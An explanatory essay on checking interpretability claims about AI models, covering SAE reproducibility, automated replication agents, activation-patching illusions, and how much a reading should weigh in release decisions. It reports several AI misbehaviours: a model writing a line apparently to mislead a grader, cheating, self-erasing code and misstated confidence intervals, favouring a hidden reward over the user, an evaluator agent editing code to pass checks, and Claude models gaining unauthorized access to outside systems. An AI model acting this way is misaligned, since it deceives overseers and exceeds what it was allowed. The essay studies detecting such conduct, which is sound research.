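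Rerunning either team's code would presumably have supported that team. Wu and colleagues made progress by proposing a fuller explanation and using it to prove that a trained network must reach at least a certain accuracy. This test is demanding because an explanation that omits something important gives a weak guarantee or none. Their explanation gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks they trained, so it was still incomplete.

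These networks are tiny and easy to train, and their task is known exactly. If competent researchers can still reach conflicting explanations of them, a single team's explanation of what Mythos Preview was doing on one line of a script deserves considerable caution.

### Whether SAEs find the same features twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training with random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If the features it finds are real parts of the model, SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same ones.

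Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a small model, Pythia 160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired off the features of the two SAEs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

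Only 42 percent of the features were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger SAEs overlapped less, which is unfortunate because developers tend to use large SAEs for large models. Earlier researchers had found more than 90 percent overlap on GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs of an older design, which Paulo and Belrose confirmed is more stable.

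A feature can have a convincing label and still not recur in another SAE. One of the unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label predicted fairly reliably which passages would activate it, yet the nearest feature in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in other languages. Still, features that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average.

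This affects how to interpret the absence of a feature from an SAE. In the case of the deleted test file, Anthropic suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned a feature for awareness of a grader. But an SAE of the same size might have learned one if trained with a different seed. Training several SAEs would help distinguish these explanations.

Even the unmatched features have some structure in common across SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each SAE. Two people could similarly draw different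 pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper, and neither pair would be the correct one. The shared subspace is real, but it would be a mistake to name each unstable feature and treat it as something the model uses.

A developer who wants to cite a feature in a system card could therefore report how often it reappears across seeds. A low rate would be a reason not to base a claim on that direction, though it would not prove that the model lacks the concept.

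Researchers can also mistake a shared starting point for independent agreement. One group used a collection of SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good results probably depended on this. NLAs could have the same problem. If two verbalizers are both first trained to imitate guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, they may agree because they learned to guess in the same way.

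### Rerunning interpretability research

People rarely rerun published interpretability studies, partly because doing so is slow and brings little credit. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for this purpose, MechEvalAgent, which they describe in *The Story is Not the Science*. The system reads a study's plan and report and runs its code. Separately, it tries to repeat the experiments without seeing the original report. It then tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new examples.

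They tried it on 30 pieces of research. Ten were published projects by people, and AI agents produced the other 20, ten by repeating known results and ten by exploring open questions. More than 90 percent of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results.

Those percentages make the research look worse than it was. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a single failed check in any run counted against the project. The checks also penalized duplicated code and any block of code that crashed, even if the next block fixed the problem. Human-written projects passed 79 percent of individual checks, and the AI agents' projects passed about 75 percent.

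In one of the more serious failures, an AI agent had to repeat a well-known study of how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. The agent identified a circuit, a small set of components that should be able to do the task alone, and reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In its own test, however, the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training. If so, it made the same kind of mistake as a forensic examiner who is swayed by knowing which suspect the police have arrested.

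In another project, an agent claimed to have found the components that matter when a model faces an unanswerable question, but disabling them did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random ones. In a third, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a more favourable 0.72, but nobody could have discovered the discrepancy by reading the report. The human projects also had problems: one lacked the code for two of its published experiments, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

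MechEvalAgent also needs checking. Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, one per project, and they agreed with the system on just over 80 percent of checks. Some of that agreement is chance, since most checks pass. If the judges and the system each passed about three quarters of the checks, 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.47. The judges found 87 problems and MechEvalAgent found 118, but only 67 were the same. In early runs, the system also sometimes edited the code it was meant to evaluate to justify a pass, although it had been told not to.

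Still, running the code helped. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from doing so, its agreement with the human judges fell to about 45 percent. The full system usually took under half an hour on an AI agent's project and about an hour on a human-written one, while the judges averaged 2.2 hours.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their AI system one claim from each of 16 recent papers but withheld the papers and their code, so the system had to design its own experiments. Three human experts gave its work average scores of 87 percent for use of data, 83 percent for experimental design, 92 percent for execution and 87 percent for analysis. Claude Code, a general programming tool given the same job, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower and sometimes replaced the appropriate method with a more familiar one.

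These scores rate the quality of the experiments, so they do not mean that nearly nine in ten claims were true. A careful experiment can refute a claim as well as support it. The marking scheme may have favoured agreement slightly, because graders checked whether the system's interpretation matched the original paper and, if not, whether the system had explained the difference plausibly. The system also had the expected result in advance. A better test would mix in false claims, as CHIVE does, and count how many the system rejects. Among the results its developers highlight, Mechanist scored lowest on safety, where human experts gave it 67 percent.

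Tools like these could make replication easy enough to become routine. But if the same few language models produce readings, grade them and then try to replicate them, they may make the same mistakes at each stage. Claude models already write the NLAs' starting descriptions, grade the output and act as the investigator in auditing games. Replication by a system built on another company's model would be more independent.

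### Testing claims about closed models

Researchers outside Anthropic can train their own network on card shuffles, but they can't look inside Mythos Preview. They can sometimes test the part of a finding that concerns a model's output. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Anyone with access to Opus 4.6 can try this, although the researchers warn that the behavior is brittle. Only people given access to the model's internals by Anthropic can check the descriptions in which the model seems to weigh the reward against the request.

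There are three main ways to let outsiders do more.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replication on open models | Whether the method works on models that anyone can inspect | Whether it works on the closed model, and whether a particular reading is right |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | The particular reading, with new samples, controls and other tools | Whether the evaluators were themselves right, since few others can check |
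| Released logs | Whether other readers draw the same conclusion from the same output | Whether the tool would produce that output again, and whether it is true |

Anthropic released its NLA training code and several trained NLAs, and outsiders have used them to show how many false claims the descriptions can contain. Lek and colleagues found a larger share of unsupported claims in the released NLAs than Anthropic had found in its own NLA for Opus 4.6. The two teams used different texts and AI judges, so the Opus NLA may be more accurate, or Anthropic's test may have been easier. Only Anthropic can run both tests on both sets of NLAs, which would take little work compared with training an NLA.

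Anthropic could hardly release the Opus NLA itself. Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the target model, so publishing the verbalizer would mean publishing an altered copy of Opus 4.6. The same is true of any closed model, so outside evaluators would have to work within the company or through a system it controls.

Such evaluators could do the most to test the macro finding by searching for similar transcripts, generating new descriptions, training a second verbalizer and running honest scripts as controls. They would need to choose their own transcripts, because a developer who selects the evidence can influence the result without changing the analysis. They would also need the right to publish an unfavourable result. Ideally, they would form their own view before hearing Anthropic's, given what happened to the expert in the Mayfield case.

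Releasing logs is the least ambitious option but would help more people. Anthropic could publish every description from the macro transcript, along with descriptions from some controls, the rule for selecting tokens and the instructions for any automated grader. Outsiders could then check whether the quoted phrases were typical and whether blind readers reached the same conclusion. Some transcripts contain private or dangerous material that a developer would have to remove. If the developer removed much of the material, readers would again depend on its choices about what to show.

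These arrangements work best together. An evaluator has good reason to doubt a reading of a closed model if the method used has failed on open models. Even if the method has succeeded on open models, the evaluator still has to test it on the closed one.

### A proposal for continuous review

A failed replication does little good if nobody hears about it. Lan and colleagues point out that useful criticism of interpretability papers often appears in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers may never find it. In one case, reported in a comment on a forum post, a researcher applied a stricter test to the well-known GPT-2 circuit and recovered only fractions of the effect that the original measure had suggested.

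They propose a public platform where people can post reruns, negative results and unfinished experiments at any time, and get credit for them. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Practices that proved useful would become shared guidelines, which users could revise as the field changed. The proposal draws partly on a standard in biology for reporting experiments on gene activity and a system in medicine for grading the certainty of evidence.

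The paper answers five objections:

- **Practical success is enough.** If a method for steering a model works, some would say it needs no further audit. Lan and colleagues reply that people still have to define "works" and choose tests that resemble real use.
- **Standards discourage new ideas.** They propose minimal rules, each with a stated justification, and want the community to remove any that prove arbitrary.
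- **Good practice is too hard to define.** Guidelines need not set a single threshold for every case. They can require basic checks and ask researchers to say how uncertain a claim is when they could not carry out a check.
- **It is too early.** They argue that early drafts will expose disagreements, and that organizing the field will be harder once it is larger.
- **Methods change too fast.** Particular tools come and go, but general approaches such as steering and finding circuits have lasted, much as good habits in programming outlive particular software.

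The replies to the last three are reasonable, especially as a completed checklist is not meant to count as proof. The reply about practical success could go further. Success at steering does not validate a reading, because a method can steer a model well even when the accompanying explanation of the model's internal processing is false.

The platform's main practical problem is that it needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet have. It would also do little for closed models by itself. For example, a page about the macro finding could collect criticism, but nobody outside Anthropic could add a rerun.

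Hair and bite-mark examiners had professional standards written within their own fields, but these did not make up for the missing error rates. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where users vote on claims, with options to give more weight to verified experts. For much of the twentieth century, verified experts would have voted to endorse microscopic hair comparison. Guidelines for interpreting model internals should therefore require known-answer tests, and the platform should display the test results more prominently than the votes.

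## Checking a single finding by other means

A method with a low error rate can still be wrong in a particular case. Fingerprint examiners rarely declare false matches, but the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, and the mistake came out only after Spanish police matched the print to somebody else.

Researchers can check a reading of a model's internals in four ways. They can change the input and predict how the output will change, alter the activations and watch what the model does, run a second tool with different weaknesses, or look for evidence outside the model, such as in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used all four on Claude Opus 4.6.

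### Replies in Russian

When early versions of Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in another language, the NLA's descriptions presented the user as a native speaker of that language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Some cue other than that word must have been enough to suggest Russian, because the descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

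The half-translated training examples that the researchers later found are also good evidence, because a mistake by the verbalizer could not have put them in the training data. But they mainly show where the language switching came from, since a model could learn from them to switch languages without ever representing the user as Russian. Even the claim about the cause would be firmer if Anthropic removed the examples, retrained the model and found that the switching stopped.

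### A wrong result from a tool

In the arithmetic case with the rigged tool, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the NLA's descriptions that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on it. They took the descriptions' mention of deception at the final answer as a sign that the model had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

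The researchers checked this with attribution graphs. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. Both the early answer and the tool's result influenced the final answer, but the early answer had more influence.

The graphs are a useful second check because SAEs are not trained on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. They support the first part of the reading, that the model had its own answer and used it. They are much weaker evidence for the second part, because a model that meant to hide the tool's result could have produced the same 491 by the same route. The system prompt also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, which might be enough to make a verbalizer write about deception.

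The researchers could test the reading further by removing the statement about hidden outputs from the input. If the talk of deception then disappears, it probably came from the prompt. They could also make the problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the reading is right, the model should then report the tool's result.

### A reward for even numbers

When Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one, the researchers could show without an NLA that the reward formula in the system prompt was responsible. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, and a larger reward made even answers more common. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model also knew about the reward and was weighing it against the request.

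Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

1. They took the NLA's description of one token, the bracket that closes the reward formula.
2. They changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the description.
3. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other.
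4. They averaged this difference over five descriptions and added it, suitably scaled, to the model's activations at that token.

The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. This comparison makes it unlikely that just any disturbance at that token would have had the same effect. But a random vector is a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model is computing. A vector made from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stronger control.

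The vector might also have made the model more obedient to the user in general. To test this, researchers could have the user ask for an even number while the formula rewards even numbers. A vector that represents "penalty" should push the model towards odd numbers, while one that only increases obedience should not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behavior itself depends on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and that it does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

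### Shifting a suspicion that nobody can observe

Unverbalized evaluation awareness is harder to check, because no measurement shows whether the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead did three things that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and counted how many transcripts the NLA method flagged.

The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method rarely flagged transcripts from real users, even when they involved harmful requests. So how often the verbalizer mentions tests depends on what the model is reading, and unpleasant subject matter alone doesn't explain the flags. But evaluations are often written like exams, and the activations may record that style without the model concluding that someone is testing it.

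The researchers steered the model with a vector, the difference between its activations for a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and for a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. The prompts stayed the same, so their wording cannot explain the change. However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the increase may show only that the verbalizer detects the vector. The decrease is more informative, but subtracting the vector from an activation could remove the word "testing" from the description regardless of what had put it there.

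**Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise. The chemistry was unchanged, so the subject and difficulty alone cannot explain the flags. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so the verbalizer may have been describing that format.

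Together, the three results are strong evidence that the method detects something related to tests. They do not show whether it detects the thought "this looks like a test" or the thought "I am being tested, so I should be careful". A developer worried that a model behaves well only when observed needs to know whether the model has the second thought.

Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might work this out only when asked, or might lie. The NLA has different weaknesses, so it would be useful to know how often the two methods agree.

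### A pathway the model does not use

Interventions seem to offer stronger evidence than descriptions. Šekrst and Geld argue that altering a state tests whether an explanation of it is true, whereas reconstructing an activation from a description tests only whether the description contains enough information. This distinction is correct but incomplete, because a successful intervention can also mislead.

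Activation patching is a common kind of intervention. Researchers run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace some of its activations with ones copied from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the copied activations seem to encode the location. Often the researchers copy only the component of the activations along one direction, which they hope represents a single concept.

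*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units that repeats its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always zero, though the output would include twice its value if it were not. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. The researchers patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along a direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally.

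| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output (2 × unit 2 + unit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch works perfectly, even though the network normally uses only unit 3. Unit 1 differs between the two runs, so patching along the mixed direction also changes unit 2, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

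The same thing happened in GPT-2. The model read sentences that introduce two people, name one of them again as the giver of something and stop just before the recipient. It normally filled in the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal the model uses to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent meant no preference remained. Copying one whole layer's hidden activations slightly increased the preference (−8 percent). But copying only a single direction within that layer, which they had trained to change the answer, reduced it by 46.7 percent.

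To test whether this direction was an illusion, the researchers removed the part of it that nothing later in the model reads. That part should not matter if the direction carries the signal, but the score fell to 13.5 percent. A direction trained in the running total that all the layers read from and add to scored 140.7 percent and still scored 127.5 percent after the same operation, so the test can distinguish a bad result from a better one.

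Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The objection has some force, since Makelov and colleagues note that in the three-unit network, one can redraw the axes so that the misleading direction becomes the genuine one. But they argue that doing this in GPT-2 would mean mixing activations from separate components. Whether or not the result counts as an illusion, if copying a whole layer's activations has almost no effect on the output, a direction within that layer that changes the output is weak evidence about the layer.

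### How much of the effect belongs to the model

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect shows what the model itself produces at that point. If researchers split the state into a part and the rest, at right angles to each other, then for small changes:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

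A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 layer, the rest would have to contribute roughly −55 percent. Even the better direction had an effect of 140.7 percent, more than the 123.6 percent Makelov and colleagues got from copying the whole state, so some of its effect probably came from how they trained it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to the training goal. A common method rewards a direction for changing the answer as much as possible. On film reviews, one such direction moved a small model's answer three times as far as swapping the entire review did. Across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the swap's effect.

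Steering with an NLA raises a similar concern, because researchers choose how strongly to steer. In the couplet about a man and a carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Steering with the difference between the two versions changed the rhyme about half the time. But when they replaced the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. For Opus 4.6, the experiment shows that the edited idea can drive the rhyme when amplified, but gives less reason to think this activation normally does.

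An intervention that has no effect is ambiguous too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a model may have several pathways that are each sufficient for a behavior, so suppressing one may change nothing even if the model was using that pathway.

### Many explanations that all fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many explanations of a network could pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every possible sub-network.

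The researchers found 85 sub-networks that did the task perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they differ on which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

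In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of sub-network explanations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks were trained on more tasks at once, up to about four. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Language models perform many tasks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than these small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there needs to show it.

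"The model wrote this line to mislead a grader" and "the model wrote this line because similar lines earned high scores" may fit one transcript equally well, but they predict different behavior when the model meets a new kind of grader. One response is that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control, even if others fit the same evidence. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's grammar, but less reassuring for a claim about motives.

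Researchers can sometimes separate two explanations by finding a case where they predict different results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. In the training examples, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would mean the model is biased, or for "male", which would not. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse.

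### Stating the assumptions

A causal claim about a model thus depends on assumptions that the experiment may not test. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want interpretability researchers to state these assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and on what basis. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each important one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

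Lin and Liu give four examples of results that researchers often report without testing the assumption behind them.

| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch acts through the model's normal pathway, and the researchers have found all the components involved |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Strengthening the feature changes behavior | The SAE's features are the model's own basic units |
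| Training a direction to match an algorithm | The model and the algorithm respond alike to interventions | The training found a real match and did not create one |
| Removing a representation that a probe found | Behavior changes, or does not | The information was in one place, and the researchers removed all of it |

Steering with an edited NLA description arguably also assumes that the reconstructor turns the new wording into a state the model might actually enter.

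Lin and Liu have only thin evidence that researchers neglect such assumptions. In their first audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Eight relied at least partly on a performance measure to support a causal claim. In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they could not have found one.

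The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to recognise. The poor agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts, since a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. A bigger risk, which they acknowledge, is that authors will paste the same list of assumptions into every paper.

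### Emotions or situations

A dispute over the Mythos Preview system card shows why it matters which of two explanations is right. Anthropic researchers had asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about 171 emotions and used the resulting activations to find a vector for each emotion. In the card, activation of the "desperation" vector rises as Mythos Preview fails at a task and falls when the model finds a shortcut, even one that involves cheating.

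*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) considers two hypotheses. The first is that the model has something that works like desperation and drives it to cheat. The second is that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left, and the vector responds because people describe such situations in the language of desperation.

If the first hypothesis is right, a developer could monitor the model for desperation as an early warning and steer it towards calm. If the second is right, steering might change the model's tone without stopping the cheating, and the monitor could miss dangerous situations that people don't usually describe in emotional terms.

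Peiris favors the second hypothesis, partly because the link between the emotions and bad behavior is inconsistent. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them rarer, yet desperation, a negative emotion, precedes cheating. In earlier work on Sonnet 4.5, adding the desperation vector increased cheating without making the model sound desperate.

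Neither point is decisive. Different negative emotions affect people differently, and a desperate person may sound composed. Peiris also finds it odd that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose while the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often pleased with wrong answers they believe are right. Her preferred hypothesis can also be made to fit almost any behavior, because one can describe a suitable "situation" afterward.

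Peiris's proposed test is better than the argument for either side. In two episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, once with code that erased itself and once by widening a confidence interval to look less suspicious. Anthropic reported SAE features and verbalizer descriptions for these episodes but no emotion vectors. She suggests measuring the vectors on the same transcripts. If they show little change while features for concealment are strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of behavior. She would also check SAE features in the cheating episodes to see whether those related to cheating become active before desperation rises.

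A flat result would answer the practical question about monitoring concealment, but it would not show what causes cheating, since desperation could drive cheating without driving concealment. Timing alone would not establish a cause either. To do that, researchers would have to change the model's situation while holding the emotion vector steady, and then do the reverse.

### When two checks share an error

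Agreement between two checks is much weaker evidence if the same mistake could produce both results. Suppose, hypothetically, that a verbalizer produces a description that mentions misleading a grader in 60 percent of cases where the model has that motive and 10 percent of cases where it does not. Such a description is six times as probable when the motive is real as when it is not, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If a second check has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, the ratios multiply, so two positive results are 36 times as probable when the motive is real.

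Suppose the second check runs the same verbalizer on the next token. It mentions the motive again 90 percent of the time after a correct first description and 80 percent of the time after a false one. The second result then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which raises it from 6 to less than 7.

Two NLAs may share errors because both were first trained to imitate Claude's guesses. The experiment with deliberately false descriptions in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that later training may not remove such errors. A verbalizer and its own reconstructor are not independent either, because they are trained together and may develop a private code, in which words have meanings specific to that pair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore also scores descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor. This can expose a private code, but the separate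 reconstructor might still learn the same false associations from the same descriptions.

An SAE differs more from an NLA, so agreement between them is stronger evidence, but only for the claims they share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLAs' descriptions, but that the descriptions were often more specific than a feature can be. A feature for "grading" supports the claim that the model represented a grader, but gives little support to the claim that it wanted to fool one.

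The most useful checks of the macro finding would leave out the verbalizer, so that any false motives in its output could not affect the results. Anthropic could run the task many times, telling the model in half the runs that no program will check the script. If the model wrote *No_macro_used=True* to mislead a checker, the line should become less common in those runs. Anthropic could also look at the program that graded the task during training to see whether a line like this could have raised the score.

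## How much a reading may count in a safety decision

A reading of a model's internals is one of many kinds of evidence a developer has when deciding whether to release the model. How much the reading should change the developer's mind depends on how often the reader would have reported the same thing if it weren't true.

### What a finding is worth

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

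likelihood ratio = (chance of the finding if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of the finding if the claim is false)

If the ratio is 1, the finding is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it provides no evidence about the claim. Otherwise, the developer multiplies the ratio by the odds assigned to the claim before anyone looked. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 percent equals odds of 1 to 99.

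The invented reader from earlier detects 80 percent of hidden thoughts about graders and raises a false alarm on 4 percent of the transcripts without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20. If one transcript in 100 contains such a thought, the odds that a given transcript contains one are 1 to 99 before the reader reports it and 20 to 99 afterward. Those odds equal a probability of 20 ÷ 119, or about 17 percent, which matches the earlier calculation.

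Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed the 4 percent rate in ordinary use, but their sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The result varies greatly across that range.

| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a report, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 62% |
| 4% | 20 | 17% |
| 14% | 5.7 | 5% |

Given the same report, the claim could therefore be more likely true than false, or very probably false. The 80 percent is an assumption, because the researchers had no transcripts in which they knew the model suspected a test.

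The starting probability matters just as much. In the macro case, someone who had seen only the script might put the chance that the model meant to mislead a grader at 50 percent. A ratio of 20 would raise that to 95 percent. But the false alarm rate then has to come from equally suspicious scripts, where false alarms are probably more common. If the verbalizer also wrote about cheating on 40 percent of innocent scripts of that kind, the ratio would be 2, and the probability would rise only to 67 percent.

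### What a clean result is worth

When a reader finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is the false negative rate divided by the share of innocent cases the reader correctly clears. For the invented reader, that is 0.20 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.21. The table shows how a clean result would change the estimate of a developer who initially sees a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden aim. The false alarm rate is 4 percent in every row.

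| False negative rate | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8.5% |
| 96% | 10% |

In the last row, the reader reports a hidden aim equally often whether or not there is one, so a clean result is no evidence either way. The false alarm rate hardly matters here. Raising it from 4 to 14 percent in the second row would change the answer only from 2.3 to 2.5 percent. A clean result is therefore worth very little unless the developer knows how often the search misses a hidden aim, which developers seldom measure.

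The few available measurements are discouraging. In the auditing game with a hidden motive, AI agents equipped with an NLA missed the motive in at least 85 percent of runs. Nobody has checked their false alarm rate, but if it were 4 percent, one run that found no hidden motive would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that a model has one from 10 percent to 9.

Running the agent many times makes it less likely to miss a hidden motive but more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose it finds the motive in 13 percent of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that 16 runs all miss it is then 11 percent, so 16 clean reports would lower the estimated chance of a hidden motive from 10 percent to about 2. But the chance of at least one false alarm on a model with no hidden motive would rise to 48 percent, so a single alarm in 16 runs would be weak evidence of one. Real runs are probably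 not independent, because all of them may miss a well-hidden motive.

A search can also miss things by leaving some material out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, using an AI agent to find the relevant ones faster, but the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. This case did not involve reading activations, but an auditor who samples 50 tokens from a long transcript runs the same risk. An error rate measured on the searched material does not apply to the rest.

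### Unequal costs

A false alarm may delay a safe model, while a false reassurance may release a dangerous one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one, the developer should hold the model back when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

Suppose the harm would be 30 times as great as the loss from the delay. The threshold for delaying is then 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. A developer who started with an estimate of 1 percent would have released the model. A report from the invented reader raises that estimate to 17 percent, which justifies a delay even though five in six such reports are wrong. With the 14 percent false alarm rate, a report raises the estimate only to 5 percent, but that is still above the threshold.

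A developer who initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim needs reassurance before releasing it. A clean result from a reader who misses 20 percent of hidden aims would lower that estimate to 2.3 percent, which would be enough reassurance, but a clean result from a reader who misses half of them would not be enough.

Criminal courts weigh the two errors the other way, because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. A hair comparison that is wrong five times in six should not help to convict anyone. So developers can borrow the tests that forensic scientists use, but not the level of proof that courts require. An alarming reading can justify a delay even if it is far too weak to support a claim that the model has a hidden aim.

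In practice, nobody can put an exact figure on the harm, and false alarms do damage beyond the delay if staff learn to ignore alarms. The developer also bears most of the cost of a delay, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model. A developer left to itself will probably set the threshold too high, which is a good reason for someone else to set it, or at least for the developer to publish it in advance.

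### What each use should require

The more surprising a conclusion is, the stronger the evidence needed to publish it. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure that a model was thinking about its grader before saying so in a system card. If the chance was 50 percent before the reading, the reading needs a likelihood ratio of 19. A reader who detects 80 percent of such thoughts would then need a false positive rate of no more than 4.2 percent. To show this, it would be enough for the reader to make no errors on about 70 similar cases in which the model was not thinking about its grader.

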